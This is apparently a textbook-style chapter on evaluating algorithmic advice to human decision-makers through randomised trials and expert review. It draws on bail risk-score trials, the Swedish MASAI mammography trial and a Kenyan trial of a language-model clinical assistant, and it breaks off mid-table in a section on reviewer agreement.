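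*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. If a case's number was even, the judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either arm. In both arms, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

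Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge and PSA chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

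Judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it (standard error 2.0), so the advice influenced them. They gave 705 signature bonds in each arm, so the advice mainly changed who received one rather than how many people did. The table also shows that judges who didn't see the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time, so agreement alone is a poor measure of influence.

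The advice did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three outcomes. Imai and colleagues published the counts for new crimes. Without the PSA, 211 of 943 people received a signature bond and offended, and 494 received one and did not offend. With the PSA, the numbers were 202 and 503 of 948. Missed risks therefore fell by 1.1 points and needless cash bail by 0.7, so total errors fell by 1.7 points after rounding. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in errors runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustment for defendants' characteristics may narrow the interval somewhat, but the raw counts are consistent with a sizeable benefit or harm.

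The evidence against letting the PSA decide alone is stronger. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while judges who decided without it set cash bail in 25%. Even at the end of the range most favourable to it, the PSA would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the judges. For violent crime, its total error was also significantly higher. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judges only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed risk. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

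They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose whether to set cash bail. Llama 3 would also have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 is old and didn't have the sworn accounts or lawyers' arguments that the judges had.

Imai and colleagues had earlier found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. It appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes but have little effect on racial differences. Judges gave signature bonds to 155 of 196 women (79%) without the PSA and 171 of 204 (84%) with it. With so few women, chance could easily produce this difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for either sex or for white or non-white defendants, but they used largely the same interim data, so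 their result is not an independent check.

### What the complete data added

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. Seeing the PSA again moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

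These changes had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. In the PSA arm 28% of cases led to a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm. Griffin and colleagues found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. They tentatively suggest that the PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested.

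If that estimate is right, the trial was unlikely to find a large effect on crime. For every 100 people with a score of 5, the advice moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, the advice would have changed the behaviour of fewer than one person. Judges' assessments of risk may therefore have improved even though crime did not change. The summary compares outcomes rather than the error rates that Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated, so the interim data remain the main evidence on accuracy.

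The summary also gives some reason to doubt the assumption that the advice affected outcomes only through the bail decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers received the PSA too, so defendants could have learned about it. The PSA also recommended a level of supervision, which the accuracy analysis ignored. If commissioners supervised high-scoring people more closely after release, and this prevented some crimes, the analysis would wrongly attribute the reduction to better choices about whom to release.

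Dane County ended the randomisation without waiting for any of these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results came four years later. The trial found no harm, so the decision probably did little damage, but the county could have collected more evidence at little extra cost by continuing to randomise.

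### A different result in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The judges made their first decision from paper files without a hearing, so defendants had almost no way to learn whether the judge had seen the PSA.

In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. When they did not see the PSA, they released 18% of people without requiring cash bail, and in 53% of all cases they required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw it, they released 24% without requiring cash bail. The published figures allow the same subtraction as before, with a new arrest within two years as the outcome.

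| Change when judges saw the PSA, in percentage points | Dane County (interim) | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | −0.4 | +5.3 |
| Missed risks | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Needless cash bail | −0.7 | −4.4 |
| Total error, equal weights | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for total error | −9.0 to +5.5 | −5.3 to −1.9 |

The fall in total error in Utah is too large to attribute to chance. It seems to have happened mainly because judges became more lenient, and only about one in six of the additional people released was arrested again. Anyone who thinks a missed risk is more than about five times as bad as needless cash bail should still prefer that judges decide without the PSA. Imai and colleagues use a more elaborate method and likewise find that the case for showing judges the PSA generally grows stronger the more harmful cash bail is assumed to be.

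*Triage Score* also questions the definition of error behind these calculations, which considers only what a person would do if released. Under that definition, setting cash bail for someone who would offend with or without it counts as correct, even though bail would not prevent the offence. If bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people, as Griffin and colleagues estimate for Dane County, most of the apparently correct cash bail decisions involve people who would offend either way. Imai and colleagues instead assess each decision by what would happen under both choices. This also requires assuming that the researchers know everything about a case that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. The assumption is plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files that judges read, but much less so in Dane County, where lawyers also spoke at the hearing.

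### How far the findings extend

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. They also found little sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools (automation bias). They describe the Dane County trial as the first field trial of its kind. Most of the other evidence compares courts before and after they adopted a tool, or uses similar non-randomised methods. One meta-analysis of 22 such studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but rated more than half of the studies as being at serious risk of bias.

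Some of the review's conclusions about Dane County are stronger than the data support. It calls the trial reasonably powered and concludes from the null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That conclusion is fair for very large effects, but the interim data cannot rule out a change of several points in total error, and the Utah figures show a significant one. The review also reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. According to the trial's counts, those judges agreed with it 75.5% of the time, and judges who did not see it agreed with it 69.9% of the time.

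Results may also depend on how readily judges accept the advice. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who often followed a tool's recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. The researchers did not randomise the advice, so other differences between the judges may explain part of this. Still, the finding suggests that when the average effect is close to zero, some judges may be ignoring the tool while others use it well.

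The Dane County trial tested one old, simple tool, the PSA, on a small number of US decision-makers. The PSA's recommendations there were harsher than the judges' own decisions, while in Utah they were more lenient, which may be the main reason the results differ. Neither trial shows what effect a machine learning model would have in the same courts, let alone in a hospital or a benefits office. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which such a model cut crime by up to 24.7%, but that figure assumes that courts follow its recommendations. An organisation considering new software should therefore measure how its own staff decide without advice, and then randomise the advice in enough cases to detect the smallest improvement that would justify using it.

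## Trials that follow decisions to their outcomes

In the bail trials, researchers could find the decisions and later arrests in court records. In other settings, the relevant outcome may take years to appear, affect one person in a thousand or need an expert to recognise it. Before such a trial starts, its designers must choose what to randomise, which outcome to count, how much worse a result they would tolerate, how many cases to include and how long to follow them. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening and a Kenyan trial of a language model in primary care show how much these choices matter.

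### Randomising cases, decision-makers or sites

At the invented benefits agency, researchers could randomise applications, caseworkers or whole offices. If they randomise applications, every caseworker decides cases in both trial arms, so differences between careful and careless caseworkers cancel out. But caseworkers who see flags on some cases may start to imitate them on the others, as judges might have done in the bail trials. Randomising caseworkers prevents this, unless those in different arms swap advice or pass cases to each other. Randomising offices also reduces that risk, and it suits software that affects something the whole office shares, such as a queue for investigations.

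Larger units make a trial less precise for its size, because cases handled by the same person or office tend to turn out alike. To compensate, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per unit, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a unit are, from 0 (no more alike than any other cases) to 1 (identical). If each caseworker handles 90 applications and ρ is 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5, so the trial needs 50% more cases. If the researchers randomise offices that handle 900 applications each, the same ρ gives a design effect of 6.

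*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 of them, individual decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Most of the rest compared the same people before and after they received advice. Only 68 of the 274 trials took place in real working conditions. The others used laboratories or invented cases, so they could not follow anyone to a real outcome. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one person corrected the extracted data, so the counts are approximate.

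### Outcomes, sample size and margins

The easiest outcome to count is often how much the decision-makers find. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 medical trials published up to November 2023. In 46 of them, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as a detection rate. These results arrive quickly, but finding more disease does not always help patients, since some of it would never have harmed them.

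Outcomes that matter more to patients are usually rarer, and rarity drives up the size of a trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the share of people who suffer the event without AI, and p₁ is the share who suffer it with AI. The table leaves out the design effect.

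| Event rate without AI | Cases per arm to detect a halving | Cases per arm to detect a fall of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1,400 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 17,300 |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 176,000 |
| 0.02% | 235,000 | 1,770,000 |

When an event is ten times rarer, the trial has to be at least ten times larger. The median trial in the review by Han and colleagues included 359 patients across both arms, which is slightly too few to detect even a halving of an event that affects one patient in five. Even if none of 1,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

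An organisation that wants AI to save work mainly needs to know that results will not get worse. No trial can prove that two arms are exactly equal, so researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They call the system no worse only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. They should choose the margin before they see any results, as with the pass mark for a silent trial. Five of the 86 medical trials used this design.

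The trial then has to run until the outcomes appear. This can take years, so researchers also need a rule for stopping early if the system is doing obvious harm.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Radiologists are scarce, so researchers at Lund University ran the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial to test whether AI could decide which scans need only one radiologist.

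In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to an arm after a radiographer took her images. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which arm she was in. In the AI arm, the commercial product Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the scan without them. In the control arm, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

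The same 16 radiologists worked in both arms. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which arm's scans to read, so they could not choose the arm they preferred.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due. To meet the criterion for success, the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than without it. Region Skåne, the health authority responsible for the trial, registered this criterion in *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021) three days before the first woman took part.

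The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Screening normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3. It found 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control arm, so they continued. By then the AI arm had required 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control arm's 83,231.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from those counts and the published sensitivity.

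| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | about 338 | about 262 |
| Sensitivity: found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University still titled its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases".

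The margin allowed for about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women screened. Deciding whether a 44% reduction in readings would justify that risk requires a value judgement, as does deciding how much weight to give a needless detention in the bail trials. Lång and colleagues say they set the margin by considering workload and interval cancers together.

The result was also close to the limit. By the usual approximation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI arm would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20. The researchers had expected 100,000 women to give at least an 80% chance of success. At the interval cancer rate in the control arm, they would have had that chance only if AI reduced interval cancers by more than a fifth. If AI made no difference, a trial of this size would succeed only about a quarter of the time, and an 80% chance would require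 about 270,000 women in each arm. A repeat trial could therefore easily fail even if the AI were just as good as two readers. This doesn't invalidate the result, because a trial that is too small for its margin is much more likely to miss a safe system than to pass a dangerous one.

### What interval cancers reveal

If both radiologists overlook the same faint shadow, the records contain two normal readings, and a check of their agreement would count the case as a success. In Skåne, agreement is even weaker evidence because the second reader can see what the first one decided. In the AI arm, 92% of scans had only one reader, so there was usually no second reading to compare. An interval cancer provides evidence independent of the readings, because it shows that a woman with a normal result had, or soon developed, a cancer that screening did not catch.

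Some interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, grow quickly after a scan that really was clear. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier reviews found highly suspicious signs on the previous scan in about 20–30% of cases. Radiologists have to go back to the old images to separate mistakes from new cancers. In Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists did this for 429 women and classed each earlier scan as truly negative, as showing minimal signs or as a missed cancer.

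A randomised trial can compare the two ways of reading without this sorting. Apart from chance differences, both arms contain the same number of cancers that no reader could have seen, so these cancel out in the comparison, like the unknown number in the bail trials.

The sensitivity figures are harder to interpret because every cancer found raises sensitivity equally, whether or not finding it helps the woman. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, AI would have prevented only about 33 interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Some would have appeared at a later screening or afterwards, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those exposes women to needless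 treatment.

The safety analysis raises some concern about needless treatment. Screening found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, in the AI arm and 38 in the control arm. Some low-grade in situ cancers never become dangerous. But the AI arm also had more invasive cancers, 184 compared with 165. If the AI is mostly finding dangerous cancers early, later screenings should find fewer of them. The trial covered only one round of screening, as AJMC (2026) notes, so it cannot show whether they do.

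The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the AI works equally well for all ethnic groups in the trial. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of breast density, but this does not show whether the same is true across ethnic groups. If one ethnic group made up a tenth of the women and had 14 interval cancers with AI and 9 without, the other women would have had 68 and 84, and the overall result would be the same.

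Recording ethnicity would have let researchers combine the figures with those from other trials, or look at more common outcomes, such as needless recalls. It would not have provided a firm answer by itself, because chance could easily produce a difference between 14 and 9. Leaving out ethnicity is typical of the field. Only 22 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed reported race or ethnicity.

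### The Kenyan trial of a language-model assistant

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial of an AI assistant for these officers at 16 clinics that a private company, Penda Health, runs in and around Nairobi. As the officer filled in the patient's record, a language model (GPT-4o) checked the entries and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red meant a critical concern, but the officer was free to ignore it.

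The researchers randomised officers because they did not think an officer could switch between working with and without the assistant and keep the two ways of working separate. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the assistant and 51 did not. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 participating patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or more specialised care, or suffering an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six experienced family doctors then judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which trial arm each patient was in.

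Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The doctors also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the doctors did not know which records came from officers who had the assistant. But officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may reflect the assistant's writing rather than better care. More direct measures of care showed little improvement. Among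 patients with a fever of at least 38°C, for example, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the assistant and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Better plans may also have little effect on outcomes for most primary care patients, because many of them recover whatever the clinician does. If the assistant improved the plan for one patient in ten, and the better plan prevented a treatment failure for one in twenty of those patients, the assistant would prevent only 5 failures per 1,000 patients.

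### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, most likely because the two arms were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the assistant and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics rather than the effect of the assistant. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

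| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The assistant reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but it appears to increase them overall because most of its patients attend the clinic with the higher failure rate. The adjusted analysis avoids this error by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows each officer to have a different failure rate, so a few busy officers with unusual results have less influence.

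The adjusted estimate is therefore better, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant. But a result that changes direction with the method of analysis is not strong evidence of benefit. If the researchers had randomised officers separately within each clinic, the arms would probably have been better balanced and the conclusion would have depended less on a statistical model.

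### Why the trial could not settle the question of harm

The researchers planned for 9,000 patients, or 4,500 per arm, which they calculated was enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The formula above gives about 2,300 per arm. Their assumed design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 3,500, and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises it to about 3,900, somewhat below their target.

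The main problem with the trial by Agweyu and colleagues was that they planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was too much to expect from a tool that officers could ignore. They estimate that the assistant led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They would have needed about 16,000 patients in each arm, after allowing for the design effect, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000. They partly blame the limited precision on a lower failure rate than they had anticipated, but the rate without the assistant was 2%, as their calculation had assumed.

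Deaths and hospital admissions were much rarer. They affected 14 patients with the assistant and 17 without it, or roughly 3 and 4 per 1,000. Detecting a 25% reduction from the rate without the assistant would take about 60,000 patients in each arm, before allowing for any design effect. Two outside researchers ran simulations for the trial and also concluded that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial's own researchers decided not to extend it.

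Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or admissions to the assistant. This makes a large and obvious danger unlikely, but the confidence interval for the odds of death or admission runs from 70% lower to 94% higher. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistant safe in their summary, but the warning in their discussion, that finding no difference does not show the arms were equally safe, fits the evidence better.

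### The panel's verdicts on 1,000 red alerts

The six doctors also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red alert. They judged both the advice and what the officer did with it.

| What the doctors judged | Verdicts per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| The assistant's advice | 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, 11 unsafe and inappropriate |
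| Whether the officer followed it | 195 fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether the officer's response was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

The doctors considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. Of the 716 unjustified responses, at most 82 involved neutral or unsafe advice, and at most 195 involved advice that officers followed fully. In at least 439, therefore, an officer did not fully follow safe and appropriate advice. The most common problem was neglect of good advice, the opposite of automation bias.

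These verdicts are an imperfect reference standard. An officer may have had a good reason that was not recorded, such as something the patient said. The doctors also had to read the assistant's advice to judge it, and that advice may have influenced their view of the right response. As with the benefits agency's unflagged applications, a review of red alerts cannot reveal the serious problems that the assistant missed.

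### How users change with exposure

People may use a system differently after six months than on the first day. Wang and Baiocchi define several effects that a single average can hide. Suppose an agency measures in the sixth month how often each of four groups of caseworkers makes the right decision.

| Flags in months 1 to 5 | Flags in month 6 | Correct decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
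| No | Yes, for the first time | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | No, withdrawn | 66% |

The immediate effect is the change when caseworkers first see the flags, here 80 − 70 = +10 points. The habituation effect is the difference between experienced and new users, 76 − 80 = −4 points. The two add up to the global effect of using flags all along, +6 points. The skilling effect is the difference that remains after the flags are removed, 66 − 70 = −4 points, so these caseworkers have become worse at deciding on their own.

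A trial that compared only caseworkers who had the flags permanently with those who never had them would show the gain of 6 points. It would not show that the flags had been more useful at first or that caseworkers had come to depend on them. The cause of the decline would also be unclear from the numbers, since caseworkers might have started to accept every flag or to ignore them all. The agency would need to interview them, or look at which flags they followed, before deciding on a remedy.

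Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge design" to separate the effects. Some decision-makers have the system throughout, and some never have it. Others start without it and receive it at staggered times, and others start with it and lose it at staggered times. In any month after the first, the researchers can compare new users, experienced users, people who have just lost the system and people who have never had it.

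Randomising individual decisions can misestimate the benefit of full adoption when exposure to the system changes users' behaviour, because users in the trial see its advice only some of the time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simplified models, users agree with the software more often the more they see of it. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and constant use eventually makes users 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Each additional agreement is right with probability 0.8 and replaces a decision that would have been right with probability 0.2, so constant use adds 20 × 0.6 = 12 points to accuracy. In a long trial that shows the advice in half of cases, users become only 10 points more likely to agree, which adds 6 points to accuracy, so the trial understates the benefit of full adoption by 6 points. If users instead tire of false alarms and start ignoring the software,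 the trial overstates the benefit.

In the Dane County bail trial, judges saw the risk score in about half of their cases, so earlier cases could have affected later ones. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review (19%) measured or otherwise dealt with such changes, although all of them exposed at least some people to the algorithm repeatedly. One reason may be that staggered trials need many people. A staggered trial of six periods has 12 different schedules, so each one contains few people. In the simulations of growing agreement, the staggered design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions when habits changed strongly, and almost 3,700 when they changed weakly.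 The median trial had 89. With so few people, the design is worth using mainly when an organisation specifically wants to know about habituation or lost skills.

Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial separated these effects. MASAI's radiologists switched between reading with and without AI, so any skill they gained or lost would have affected both arms. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in the safety analysis, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe. In Kenya, some of the officers without the assistant may have used a nearly identical tool in an earlier quality-improvement study at Penda Health. If so, the trial did not compare the assistant's users with a group that had never used such a tool.

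### Is the model outdated before its trial ends?

MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024. The Kenyan trial was much quicker, but far stronger models had replaced GPT-4o by the time its results appeared. It is therefore unclear how well the results of such trials apply to the systems now on sale.

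The objection is strongest when a trial finds little or no benefit. A newer model might give better advice, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark". But officers already left most of the good advice at least partly unused, and a better model would not fix that unless officers also trusted it more. Testing the model alone cannot show whether they would. The trial's failure rates and the differences between clinics also remain useful for planning a larger trial.

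When a trial uses images, researchers can rerun part of it. The MASAI team is storing its mammograms so that it can score them with newer software and compare the scores with the known outcomes. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly scored 117,709 stored scans from Norway with both versions of Transpara. A score of 10 would have sent a scan to two readers under MASAI's rules.

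| Scans with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Needless recalls by radiologists (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The new version was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at giving the highest score to those they had missed. It raised 58 of the cancers found at screening to a score of 10 but lowered 11 from 10, so under MASAI's rules those 11 would have had one reader instead of two. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it. An organisation would have missed these losses if it had assumed that an update could only help.

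Rescoring takes far less time than a new trial, but it cannot show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores. If a new version changes the scores substantially or presents its advice differently, the organisation should test people's decisions again. This is easier if the organisation keeps randomising a small share of cases or staff after adoption, because each new version then has a comparison group from its first day.

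## Expert review of individual decisions

A trial compares error rates, but it doesn't necessarily show which decisions were wrong or why. To find out, an organisation can ask experts to decide a sample of cases again, much as six doctors did with the red alerts in the Kenyan trial. This kind of review needs no control group and can begin with the first live case. In 2026, the US state of Utah made such a review the main test of whether an AI system may renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

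### The steps of a review

The hypothetical benefits agency wants experienced caseworkers to check its software's output on last month's 2,000 applications. It can't check them all, so it draws a sample by computer before anyone opens a file. If reviewers could swap a thick file for a thin one, the sample would contain too few difficult cases.

The agency then removes the flag, the risk score, the original caseworker's decision and any later information from each file so that they don't sway the reviewers. When it can't hide the AI's output, for example because the AI wrote the case notes, reviewers can at least write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

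Two reviewers judge each file separately against written criteria. A usable criterion is "income is misstated by enough to change the payment," not "the application looks suspicious." The criteria should also state what evidence the reviewers use. Reviewers who have only the software's input data can judge whether it reached the right conclusion from that data, but they can't discover a second job that the applicant was never asked about. To find errors caused by missing facts, they need more evidence from the agency, such as payroll tax records.

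When the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague or a panel settles the case, a step called adjudication. The adjudicator should not know which verdict matches the software's. The agency should also send the adjudicator some cases that both reviewers agreed on, because people with the same training can make the same mistake.

Once the verdict is final, reviewers see the system's output and grade any error by severity, so that a one-day delay does not count the same as a wrongful refusal. The grade should reflect the harm an error could have done as well as the harm it did, because a colleague who caught it by luck may miss it next time. Reviewers also record the cause of each error, such as an unreadable payslip, a missing document or a bad rule, so the agency knows what to fix.

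### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In the hypothetical month, the software wrongly flagged 170 of the 470 applications it flagged and missed mistakes in 200 of the other 1,530. These 370 errors give a true error rate of 18.5%. The agency doesn't know this rate and can review only 200 files. The table compares three ways of choosing them, assuming that the reviewers judge every file correctly.

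| Sample of 200 files | Errors that reviewers can expect to find | 95% margin on the overall error rate | 95% margin on the false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | ±5 points | ±13 points |
| Stratified: 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 49 | ±5 points | ±8 points |
| Targeted: 200 flagged | 72 | no estimate possible | ±5 points |

In a random sample, every file has the same chance of selection, so the agency can estimate the error rate directly from the results. But only about 47 of the 200 files would be flagged, too few for the agency to learn much about the flags.

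A stratified sample sets the number of files drawn from each part of the caseload, so small groups can be well represented. If 40 applicants used an interpreter, a 10% random sample would include about four of them, but a stratified sample could include all 40.

A targeted sample concentrates on the cases where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. Reviewers find the most errors per hour with this kind of sample, so it is the best choice for an agency that mainly wants to correct mistakes.

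Stratified samples need a correction before they give an overall rate. The raw result here would be 49 errors in 200 files, or 24.5%, which is too high because half the sample is flagged files and flagged files contain more errors. The remedy is to weight each error by the inverse of its file's chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (1 ÷ πᵢ) over all the errors found

N is the number of decisions in the caseload, and πᵢ is the chance that file i is sampled. The agency reviews 100 of the 470 flagged files, so each reviewed file represents 4.7 flagged files. Each reviewed unflagged file represents 15.3 unflagged files. Reviewers find about 36 errors in the flagged sample and 13 in the unflagged sample. The estimated error rate is therefore (36 × 4.7 + 13 × 15.3) ÷ 2,000, or 18.4%, which differs from the true rate only because of rounding.

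The agency can spend most of its reviewers' time on risky cases and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every file has a known, nonzero chance of selection. That chance should not be tiny. If the agency reviewed 190 flagged files and only 10 unflagged ones, each of those 10 would represent 153 unflagged files, and one more error among them would raise the estimate by almost 8 percentage points.

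Weighting cannot correct for files that had no chance of selection. If the agency reviews only flagged applications, the results can improve while the system performs worse. Suppose the agency responds to the false flags by raising the threshold, and the software now flags 200 applications, 30 of them wrongly. The error rate in the reviewed files falls from 36% to 15%, but the number of missed mistakes rises from 200 to 330, and reviewers see none of them.

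### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Before relying on its reviewers, the agency should check how consistently they judge the same files. The simplest measure is the percentage of files on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of decisions at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

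κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each approves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of 1,000 decisions and agree on 92%.

| | Reviewer B approves | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 910 | 40 |
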